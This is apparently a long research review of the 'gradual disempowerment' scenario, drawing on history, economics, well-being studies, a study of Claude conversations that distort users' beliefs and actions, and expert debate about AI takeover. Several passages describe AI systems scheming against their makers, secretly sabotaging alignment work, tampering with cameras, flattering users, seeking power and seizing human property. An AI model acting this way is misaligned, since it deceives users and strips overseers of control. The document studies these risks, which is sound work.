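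*The Survival of the Royals* (Batinti, Costa-Font and Shandar, 2025) studied 845 European monarchs and relatives over three centuries. On average, monarchs lived 5.2 to 7.1 years longer than their relatives or the general population of their time. This advantage persisted after monarchs became largely ceremonial. Batinti and colleagues suspect a position of authority brings a healthy kind of stress and a sense of control.

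Some of the rulers' advantage in lifespan, though, must come from the way succession works, because a prince who dies young never becomes king. In one set of estimates by Batinti and colleagues, rulers outlived their relatives by 24 years, but the gap shrank to 10 or 11 when the researchers left out everyone who died before age 14. It would probably shrink further if they also left out relatives who died before the ruler came to the throne. They also chose countries with fairly stable monarchies, which tilts the sample towards kings who were not executed.

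Holding power was dangerous for European rulers. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* covers 673 rulers who reached the age of 40, going back to the Middle Ages. Of these, 91 (more than one in eight) died of unnatural causes. A king may be safer when he has no power for others to fight over.

Unlike the contented but deceived family, a modern king knows his position. He can read a bill before he signs it, and he understands that signing is a formality. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be harder for people in an AI-run state, who would remain sovereign on paper but might find decisions too complex to review without still more AI. A king's ministers also answer to voters, so the power he lost went to other people, who have mostly used it to get things that people want. The family's power would go to systems that don't answer to voters.

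### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that depends on taxes from AI companies to behave like today's rentier states. The record of oil exporters gives some idea of how that would affect citizens.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, draws the same comparison and urges governments to pass such laws before they lose their reason to look after citizens. As evidence, it says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. It gives no figures, and the description does not fit Saudi Arabia or Oman, where most citizens live in reasonable comfort, with free schools and medical care.

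Economists call the bad effects of such wealth the resource curse, and they have argued about it for decades. Sachs and Warner found in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995) that countries with large resource exports around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Michael Ross reported in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-dependent countries also tended to be less democratic. But countries differ in many ways besides oil, and those differences could explain the pattern. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, as far back as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource income to make a country more authoritarian.

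Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about the late 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. If this is right, the danger comes from a government's income rather than from the resource, which strengthens the comparison with AI taxes. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argued in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that resource wealth slows growth only where institutions are weak.

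Norway and Equatorial Guinea are close to the two extremes. Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, has been ruled by the same president since a coup in 1979 and began exporting a lot of oil in the 1990s. The table shows rounded United Nations estimates for 2022.

| | Norway | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, adjusted for prices | $69,000 | over $10,000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 83 years | 61 years |
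| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 2 | over 70 |

Norway's much higher income does not explain the whole gap. Morocco has almost no oil and an income of about $8,000 per person, yet life expectancy there is about 75. Malaria and HIV account for part of the difference, and so does the distribution of the money. At the height of the boom, Equatorial Guinea's income per person was on paper as high as some European countries'. But a 2006 survey put about three quarters of its people below the national poverty line, and their legal share in the nation's oil was worth very little to them.

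Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969. The government invests its oil income in a fund, which held about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024, or roughly $300,000 per inhabitant. The government's rule is to spend about 3% of the fund a year. This arrangement looks much like the endowment that Davidson proposed for a world without wages, and it has lasted through many changes of government.

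But Norway has always depended on its people's work. Most adults have jobs and pay high taxes. A Norwegian government that neglected its schools would soon lose votes and run short of engineers and nurses. Norway is good evidence that sound institutions can handle a great deal of unearned money, but much weaker evidence that they would survive once nobody needed the citizens' labour.

Qatar comes closer to the scenario in this respect. Foreign workers make up the great majority of its population and do nearly all the work in private companies. Qatari citizens pay no income tax, and many have well-paid government jobs. They live long and comfortable lives with little say in government. In 2021 they elected most of an advisory council for the first time, and in 2024 they voted in a referendum to end those elections.

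Qatar is a difficult case for the view that people have influence because institutions need their work. It could not function without its foreign workers, who have almost no influence, yet it looks after its citizens, whose labour it needs much less. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that any one foreign worker is easy to replace, and that a ruling family needs loyal citizens for reasons other than work. Citizens can also still protest or revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and it is hard to believe that he would have spent as much without the uprisings.

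### Human successors

In all of these cases, the people who gained power had the same basic needs as the people who lost it. Victorian factory owners breathed the same air and caught the same diseases as dukes. When Parliament took over from the king, its members still wanted harvests and safe roads. Even a corrupt oil minister needs a hospital, though he may use one abroad. AI systems that ran an economy for their own purposes would not have this reason to keep farms or hospitals going, and land and energy might go to more profitable uses.

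Barnett thinks that the law, rather than shared needs, protects the weak. He pointed out that any individual is helpless against the rest of society, yet most people do not live in fear of it. Retired people live on savings and pensions with no labour to offer, and humans could do the same among AI systems. Ian Turner replied by asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep people out of their habitat.

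Turner's comparison is a little unfair, since people would write the first laws and AI systems would start out under them. But the law has protected retired people and dukes in a society where judges, police officers and voters expect to grow old, and often own something themselves. Barnett's argument depends on the law still protecting people once its enforcers no longer have anything in common with them, a situation no duke or king ever faced. AI systems might have their own reasons to uphold property law, for example if they relied on it in dealing with each other.

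The old elites could also bargain. George III had lands to trade for his allowance, and in 1911 the Lords gave up their veto only after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would outvote them. Each side understood what the other wanted and could tell whether it had kept its word. The family with the heron photographs may own something worth trading, but it cannot reliably tell what it got in return.

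When bargaining failed, people could sometimes overthrow their rulers because the rulers relied on human soldiers. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on demonstrators. The next day whole regiments refused to fire again and joined the crowd. The tsar abdicated within a week.

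## Studies of money without work, loss of control, and products people regret

Researchers can't learn how a duke felt about his life from his will and his age at death, but they can ask living people about theirs. Many people have experienced one part of the gradual-loss scenario, although nobody has yet lived in the scenario itself. Some have received a lot of money without working for it, others have lost a job or had little say in their own affairs, and a great many use products they wish did not exist.

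### Money that nobody had to earn

Lotteries are useful for studying unearned wealth because chance determines who gets rich. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had entered on the same terms but won different amounts, and they published their analysis plan before seeing any answers. The prizes totaled $277 million after tax, and most of the evidence comes from prizes of $100,000 to $800,000.

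Each $100,000, roughly two years of a typical household's disposable income, raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10 (0.037 standard deviations). The gain showed no sign of fading. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from people feeling better about their finances. The money had less effect on their satisfaction with their health, friends, relatives or society.

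The lottery result modestly supports the view that the scenario's rich families would be better off than people today, but it is hard to extrapolate to much larger gains. Well-being tends to rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If we fit the lottery result to that pattern, people who became 25 times richer would go from the sample's average of 7.2 to about 10.5, on a scale that stops at 10. Some of the winners' satisfaction may also come from becoming richer than their neighbours, whereas in the scenario the neighbours get rich too.

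Most of the winners also kept their jobs and worked only a little less than before. The study therefore tests the effects of having more money, but hardly tests life without work.

The motive for an American experiment was closer to the question of AI and jobs. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments because its co-founder Sam Altman believed that people might need a basic income as AI replaced them at work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 at the start, received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

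In the September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, the payments reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points. An earlier version put the fall at 2.0 points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. Recipients used the time mainly for leisure and did not find better jobs. On either figure, the payments did not change whether most recipients took part in the labour market, which is unsurprising because they knew the money would stop.

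Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they were back at the control group's level. The trial may have been too small to detect a lasting gain of the Swedish size, so the two results may not conflict. At the Swedish rate, $36,000 would raise life satisfaction by about 0.013 standard deviations, and a comparison of 1,000 people with 2,000 cannot reliably detect effects much below 0.1. The Americans were poorer, so each dollar should have done more for them, but the trial could have missed even several times the Swedish effect. Still, the first-year gain did not last, which is a reason to doubt that a monthly payment would keep people content.

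### Losing a job without losing the income

Unemployed people are usually much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann examined how much of this gap comes from lost income. They used surveys that questioned the same working-age German men year after year, so they could compare each man's satisfaction before and after he lost his job. Losing the job lowered the men's satisfaction much more than losing the income did.

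Much of the harm of unemployment seems to depend on what other people are doing, so the family in the scenario, living on dividends, might avoid much of it. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they retired. Their daily lives changed little, but nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In Britain, Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployment hurt people less if their partner or many others in their region were also out of work. Nobody in the scenario has a job, so most of the embarrassment would presumably disappear.

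*Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues, 2010) found that unemployed Germans' days were about as pleasant overall as those of Germans with jobs. Both groups reconstructed the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed enjoyed similar activities less than people with jobs did, but they spent more time on pleasant activities and none at work, which most people enjoy less than their free time.

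The best evidence that work matters for its own sake comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to paid work, the same amount of money without work, or a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone did, and 66% of the workers said they would carry on for a while without pay.

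Camp residents have very little else to do, and few legal ways to earn a living. The family in the scenario has a large house, two children and money for any hobby, so its life would probably be more like that of a pensioner with a garden than that of a refugee. The refugees' situation is closer to absolute disempowerment, because they are poor and idle and depend on organisations that do not need them. The Bangladeshi results suggest that a basic income would leave people in that position with an important need unmet, even if it paid for their food.

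### Having a say

A nursing home can provide everything for its residents while leaving them nothing to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) reports an experiment on 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the manager reminded residents that they could arrange their rooms and complain about anything they disliked. They could also choose a plant and look after it themselves. On another floor, he told residents that the staff wanted to make them happy, and nurses handed out the plants and watered them.

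Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more active and said they were happier. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. The experiment is famous, but it is weak evidence, because a difference in deaths that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors instead of individuals, so some other difference between the floors could explain the results.

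Richard Schulz studied 40 residents of a retirement home and had students visit some of them. Residents who could decide when the visits took place did better than those visited at random times. But residents who were only told in advance when a student would come did just as well as those who decided, so knowing what to expect may have helped more than deciding. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up in 1978, after the visits had ended, those who had chosen or known the visit times had declined sharply, and the others had not. If this pattern holds more widely, the generation that loses its influence would suffer more than grandchildren who never had any. This is only a suggestion, because each group had about ten people.

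Much larger studies have looked at control over one's work. In *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (1997), Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues followed 10,308 London civil servants. Those who reported little control over their work in two surveys three years apart had nearly twice the odds of later developing heart disease as those who reported a lot of control both times. The link also appeared when managers, rather than the workers themselves, rated how much control the jobs allowed. But jobs with little control, and the people who hold them, differ from others in many ways, so the lack of control may not explain the whole link.

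Later research found a smaller effect. In *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (2012), Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on nearly 200,000 workers from 13 European studies. Workers whose jobs combined heavy demands with little control had a 23% higher risk of heart disease. The increase was 43% in previously published data but only 16% in unpublished data, which suggests that larger effects had been more likely to be published.

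The jobless family in the scenario has nearly complete control over its own days, because no employer sets its hours, but it lacks influence over everyone else's decisions. The closest studies of such influence come from Switzerland, where citizens have much stronger rights to demand referendums and propose laws in some cantons than in others. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), scored these rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with how over 6,000 residents rated their lives. For each additional point on the rights scale, the share of people who gave their lives the highest rating was 2.8 percentage points higher.

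Frey and Stutzer also found that foreigners, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them, benefited less from living in a more democratic canton. They concluded that people value taking part as well as the better policies it may bring. This would count against the scenario even if AI-run governments served people perfectly.

David Dorn, Justina Fischer and colleagues (2008) challenged the result in *Direct democracy and life satisfaction revisited*. They used a more recent Swiss survey and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they accounted for language and religion. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and their residents may answer questions about happiness differently. Thousands of people took part in each survey, but there are only 26 cantons to compare.

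A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so if Frey and Stutzer are right that voters gain from taking part, most of that gain must come from feeling that they have a say. The contented but deceived family would still have that feeling, since it votes and its party wins. The Swiss result is therefore bad news mainly for the rich but frustrated family.

### Products that people use and wish away

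Effectiveness, the e in the rule of thumb, would be 1 if people always got good value from what they chose. The clearest evidence that it is below 1 today comes from research on social media.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to close their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to close their accounts and checked that they had. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

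After the four weeks, many people did not fully return to Facebook. Those who had gone without it used it about a fifth less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again. This suggests that the amounts people first asked for were partly a mistake, but Allcott and colleagues pointed out that even the lower amounts implied that users got substantial value from the service.

An experiment before the 2020 election was much larger. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied the political attitudes of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the effect on users' emotional state, measured by an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Six weeks without Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.041, compared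 with leaving for only one week. These effects are small. For comparison, the Swedish estimate for happiness is 0.016 per $100,000 won, though that describes people many years after a win, and nobody knows whether the benefit of leaving Facebook would last.

People may keep using a product even when they know they use it too much. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 Americans' use of social media and similar apps on their phones. Participants who could set binding limits on their future screen time chose to use the apps less, although nobody paid them to. From this and other results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use. At that rate, someone who spends two of their five free hours a day on such apps would spend about 37 minutes, or 12% of their free time, on something they would have preferred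 not to do.

A product can also be worth using only because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on college students, with real money at stake, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). TikTok users wanted $59 on average to leave the platform for four weeks while other students stayed, but they would have paid $28 on average for all the students, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. By this measure, nearly two thirds of TikTok's active users and almost half of Instagram's would have been better off if the platform had not existed.

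The usual economic measure would use the $59 and record a large benefit. By the rule of thumb, however, TikTok has negative effectiveness for these students, because they would pay to live in a world without it. The overall conclusion for both platforms was the same in the published version (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025). College students are a narrow sample, and older people may feel less pressure to join. But the students were not deceived. They understood their situation quite well and could not improve it by leaving on their own.

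Social media is only a small part of what people consume, and students who regret TikTok may be satisfied with other things they buy, so we can't use these studies to determine whether e for the whole economy is 0.6 or 0.9. They do show that e can fall below zero in a competitive market where people choose freely, so growth in social media would not make its users better off. The platforms' software selects posts largely by predicting what will hold people's attention, the kind of measurable target that worried Christiano.

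### Handing decisions to a chatbot

People have also begun to ask AI systems for personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude read and rate the conversations. In a test sample, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human reader's on a four-level scale.

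The researchers looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, what they valued or how they acted. A user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes on little evidence, tell the user what matters in a relationship, or write a breakup message. The table uses the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column is based on a different set of conversations, which users had rated thumbs up or down.

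| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Approval when the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Below average |

These are rates of risk, because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. About 1 conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,500 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following advice do not always come back to say so. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made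 up about 40% of all conversations.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, whichever kind of distortion was involved. Approval fell below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Some of them said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy against them, kept giving high ratings even after they seemed to have acted on the belief.

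The believers in conspiracies resemble the contented but deceived family, from whose approval the charity can learn nothing about the wetland. A company that trained its chatbot only to win approval would risk teaching it to mislead people in ways they enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. When the researchers repeatedly picked the answers that this model scored highest, answers that took over the user's judgement became neither much more nor much less common.

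Among conversations that users had rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss their troubles.

Other studies of AI use are more reassuring. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in depth. Participants consistently linked their continued use to feeling more able to get things done. The researchers work at or with Google, which sells a chatbot, and people whose adviser flatters them would also be expected to feel greater agency. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots described asking them about everything from restaurants to "work, health, and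 life decisions". Some believed this helped them decide well, while people around them tended to see it as a sign of struggle.

Researchers at Stanford University studied how people use Claude, and Anthropic (2026) gave them summaries of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated something consequential, meaning it affected others or was hard to undo. But in nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what it wrote. Most users currently seem to delegate work without giving up control of it, though some understand the results much better than others.

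None of this research covers the rich but frustrated family. The definition of disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* excludes anyone who sees the world accurately, knows what they value and acts on it, even if nothing they do has any effect. It would therefore exclude the parents who know about the herons.

### Subjects who lived among human institutions

Everyone in these studies lived in a society that people still ran. When a Swedish lottery winner paid for a new roof, the builder wanted more customers, and the winner could see whether the roof leaked. The lottery study therefore measures what more money does at the present level of e, not at 4%. Testing the effect at 4% would require an economy where e was that low.

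The people in these studies can also correct their mistakes. Facebook users who logged off had friends to meet. Someone who sent a message that Claude had written could learn from the reply that sending it was a bad idea. The students who felt trapped by TikTok could ask their university or government to act for all of them. Governments sometimes do this. Since December 2025, Australian law has required the large platforms to keep out children under 16. In Christiano's story, such a complaint leads to a law that addresses the problem in name only.

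Most of these studies rely on people's own reports of how satisfied they are, and those reports might become unreliable. Reported life satisfaction is one of the easily measured goals in Christiano's essay, so future software might be trained to raise it. The Swedish lottery players surveyed in 2016 had not spent years using software trained to make them give a particular answer, and the statisticians who surveyed them had no reason to want one.

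Each study also changed one thing for a limited time. The cash payments ended after three years, and the break from Facebook ended after a few weeks. Lindqvist and colleagues looked back as far as 22 years, but only at people who had become richer than those around them while the rest of the country stayed much the same.

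## How long the condition would last, and what specialists expect

A rich family without influence might live better than most people do today, but only while its comfort lasts. Suppose somebody lives for 60 years after AI has taken over the work. By the rule of thumb, each comfortable year scores 1.0, against 0.6 for a year today. If people's share of the economy then falls to 1%, every later year scores 0.02. This person's average matches today's 0.6 only if the comfortable period lasts about 36 years. If it lasts 20, the average is 0.35.

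Some specialists expect the condition to last about a year, while others expect several decades. A few see no strong reason why it should end in disaster.

### Shulman and Christiano on the middle state

Carl Shulman, who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, worried in 2019 that *What failure looks like* would mislead readers. Vox had summarised the first part of the essay as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman pointed out that by then any effective army would consist of robots, and that AI systems with bad goals would come to control those armies and take what people owned. People could not fight back, even if they were united.

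Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about how the story ends. He still did not expect robots to kill anyone early in the slow failure, because engineers could train them to act in ways that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after people had lost control. But he expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a burst of extremely fast technological change, so people's position would soon get worse. He guessed that a takeover by force would follow within roughly a year, depending on how early things had gone wrong. He also said that the most misleading sentence in his essay was the line about spreading through the stars, which closes the first part.

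Shulman reminded Christiano that he had once described an AI system tampering with the cameras. Christiano replied that he thought people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. If so, the most likely failures are near misses, in which people prevent the crude disasters but overlook the subtle ones. Someone who expects alignment to go badly would find total failure more realistic and would have less reason to think about a comfortable middle period.

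Christiano wrote about this period, even though it might be short, because he thought it was the last time anybody could change the outcome. Once robot armies are killing people, he said, a sensible observer would blame the earlier moment when everything got out of control. He also feared that readers who pictured killer robots would underestimate the problem, because telling a machine not to kill people is the easy part of it.

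Shulman thought "the intermediate scenarios are unstable". He expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it immediately to build better aligned AI, and to undo most of the harm from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If people had lost the power to undo such things, he expected them to lose nearly all control of the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems kept obeying the Japanese.

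The two positions are compatible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each year of the middle period people have a 3% chance of regaining control for good and a 6% chance of losing it for good. The period then lasts 11 years on average, and people regain control in one case out of three. If both chances are ten times smaller, the period lasts 111 years on average, but the share of good outcomes is the same. A longer period is better for the people living in it, but their descendants' prospects depend on the ratio of the two chances, and Christiano wanted people to work on that ratio.

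### Whether people could use AI to correct course

A commenter named SoerenMind saw a gap in Shulman's argument. AI systems with slightly wrong goals may also pursue the wrong goal when people ask them to improve alignment. Asking for this help works if people can check the answers, but if people could do that, supervising AI would have been fairly easy from the start.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the scenario differs most from other AI risks when AI stays somewhat misaligned, and he doubts this would last. Millions of AI systems would spend years working on alignment while society drifted, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If they are good enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they fail because they are secretly sabotaging the work, the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

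Davidson also describes systems that pursue only their reward and would neither help people solve the problem nor hide it. The wetland charity's software may be like this, in which case it would not try to stop an inspector from visiting the site. Davidson thinks people would probably notice such a situation. But he says the middle state might last anyway, particularly if engineers learned how to make AI truthful and loyal but people chose other products.

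He then tried to construct the most convincing version of that world and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some people still buy truthful AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as an attack on their own choices and ignores the studies that support the warnings. Those who worry most about the trend start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Everyone in this story could find out what is happening, which makes it a better answer to Shulman than a story in which people are simply fooled.

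AI systems could also overturn the middle state. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted in the 2019 discussion that they would. The systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police each other. He wrote that every head of government could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai answered that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without close coordination. He thought today's leaders refrain because they would gain little from a coup. AI systems might have more to gain if they expected people to reclaim their influence, or saw a chance to seize human property in the confusion.

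According to a comment under his essay, Christiano later said that the slow failure becomes permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power. If he is right, the harm from badly chosen targets might be reversible as long as AI systems don't seek power. In that case, the harm would last a long time but would not meet definitions of existential catastrophe that require permanence.

### Competition after the comfortable years

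Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control to AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he argued that humanity must first make AI do what its users want, and then find a stable arrangement in which people keep control even though machines are better at everything. He expects people to fail at the second task by default.

Mowshowitz's main reason is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The most effective way to achieve a goal will be to give it to an AI system and let the system gather resources without supervision. Many systems would therefore become independent, some because people deliberately set them free, and would compete with each other for resources that people need. This could happen without a conspiracy against humanity. Mowshowitz drew a comparison with monkeys, which survive because many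 people want them to and have the means to protect them, not because humans compete with each other.

Mowshowitz warned that "gradual" may mean only a few years. He quoted the AI researcher known as davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away but extinction ten to twenty years away, because robots are hard to build. People could therefore live in comfort for a decade or more after their last chance to keep control had passed. Mowshowitz thought it possible that this chance had already passed by early 2025.

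The argument explains why owners would loosen their control better than it explains why the independent systems should end up with so much of the economy that people starve, and it includes no estimate of how fast their share would grow. As the arithmetic of dilution showed, owners' share of the economy can shrink for decades while their living standards rise. Even Mowshowitz sees a way out similar to Shulman's. If people really have aligned AI that is cleverer than they are, they can ask it how to avoid disempowerment. He worries that they will have taken irreversible steps before they ask.

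David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower decline in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects the short run to look very good for the average person, as nearly all goods and services become cheaper and better. People might then sit in their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps growing and nobody has much reason to push them further aside. He said the frightening phase begins when something basic, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce again.

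Energy use gives a rough idea of how long that could take. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 20% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about fifty years. Better efficiency would delay this, but a shortage of land near cities or power stations could come much sooner. A couple aged forty when the growth began could be rich for the rest of their lives, and their grandchildren could face the shortage.

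Duvenaud imagines a small group of people occupying an acre of land and using its sunlight to keep a few brains running. The same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and deserving, so the government begins to regard this use of the acre as criminally decadent. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against the alternative, in which people collect a small rent forever because keeping them alive costs so little, but he claims that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

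### If every AI system served its owner

Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who both work on AI safety, questioned the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds. Another participant in the online discussion said that he and they considered gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself, though Greenblatt and Roger's own statements were more conditional.

Greenblatt said the problem would not be existential if people had AI systems that faithfully served them as individuals. He agreed that there would be trouble if every system instead served the mission of some organisation, such as a charity. People would ask their own AI what a proposed form of government would lead to, and would choose another if the answer was that everyone would lose power. He argued that ordinary selfishness should be enough for some humans to retain power, because shareholders and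 politicians want to keep theirs. He thought a seizure of power by a few people was much more likely than a loss of power by all.

One alternative he thought fairly plausible was that conflict during a period of very rapid change would kill more than half of humanity. He called this obviously very bad, but it would not leave all humans without power. Specialists who say that a risk is not existential may still expect most people to be far worse off than today.

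Roger based his doubts on three conditions that he thought would probably hold. The first was that AI systems would be honest enough for their makers to prevent gross lying and tampering. The second was that nobody powerful would give AI systems strong property rights before they were fully aligned, and the third was that there would be no global war. He agreed that each condition would be hard to restore once lost. He put the chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against its makers at perhaps 20%, and the chance of gross lying without scheming at perhaps 10%. Together, these estimates give the first condition about a 28% chance of failing. Since its failure would be catastrophic in many other scenarios too, he thought researchers might do better to work on honesty directly.

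A defender of the paper answered Greenblatt with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided that its human members stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in control. The model is useful because it shows how humans could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the loser is destroyed after a week. It would not follow if Team B could survive with slightly less power, or if the teams could agree to keep humans in charge on both sides.

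Davidson thinks such an agreement would be fairly easy because there are few leading AI companies and even fewer leading states, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each leader could have a truthful adviser warning of what was coming. He cannot see how the American and Chinese presidents and a handful of chief executives would all lose their power in these circumstances. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The versions of gradual disempowerment that he finds convincing involve one of those two outcomes.

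In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors said he might change his mind about whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might invent new kinds of threat that make a settlement impossible. He compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Honest human representatives speak up for the monkeys, though some monkeys have better access to them than others. The representatives see the danger but are a small and unimportant group of voters. Companies bid for the land, the government taxes it, and even the monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell them and then go broke paying rent.

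This disagreement matters for a comparison with today because the two sides predict different victims. If Davidson and Greenblatt are right, humanity as a whole would keep control, but the family with the heron photographs may still lose its influence, and possibly its income, to much richer people.

### Whether people would accept it

All these accounts give competition a large role and protest a small one. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that this makes them implausible. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes each problem worse, but none that slows it down.

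Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change how AI develops. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Those who lose their work may organise against those who live off the AI industry. Countries with different laws and traditions will adopt AI at different speeds. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist being told what to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction to the mere expectation of superhuman AI that is strong enough to alter its development, which means a forecast of disempowerment might help to prevent it.

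Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they give reasons for doubting it. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and states could use AI to shape what citizens believe. The charge that the original paper ignores opposition is therefore too strong, though the paper doesn't explain how a struggle would go. Duvenaud has since given part of an explanation. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and a lot of free time, their protests would be so effective that a state which tolerated them would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict civil liberties, and could do so because they would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work.

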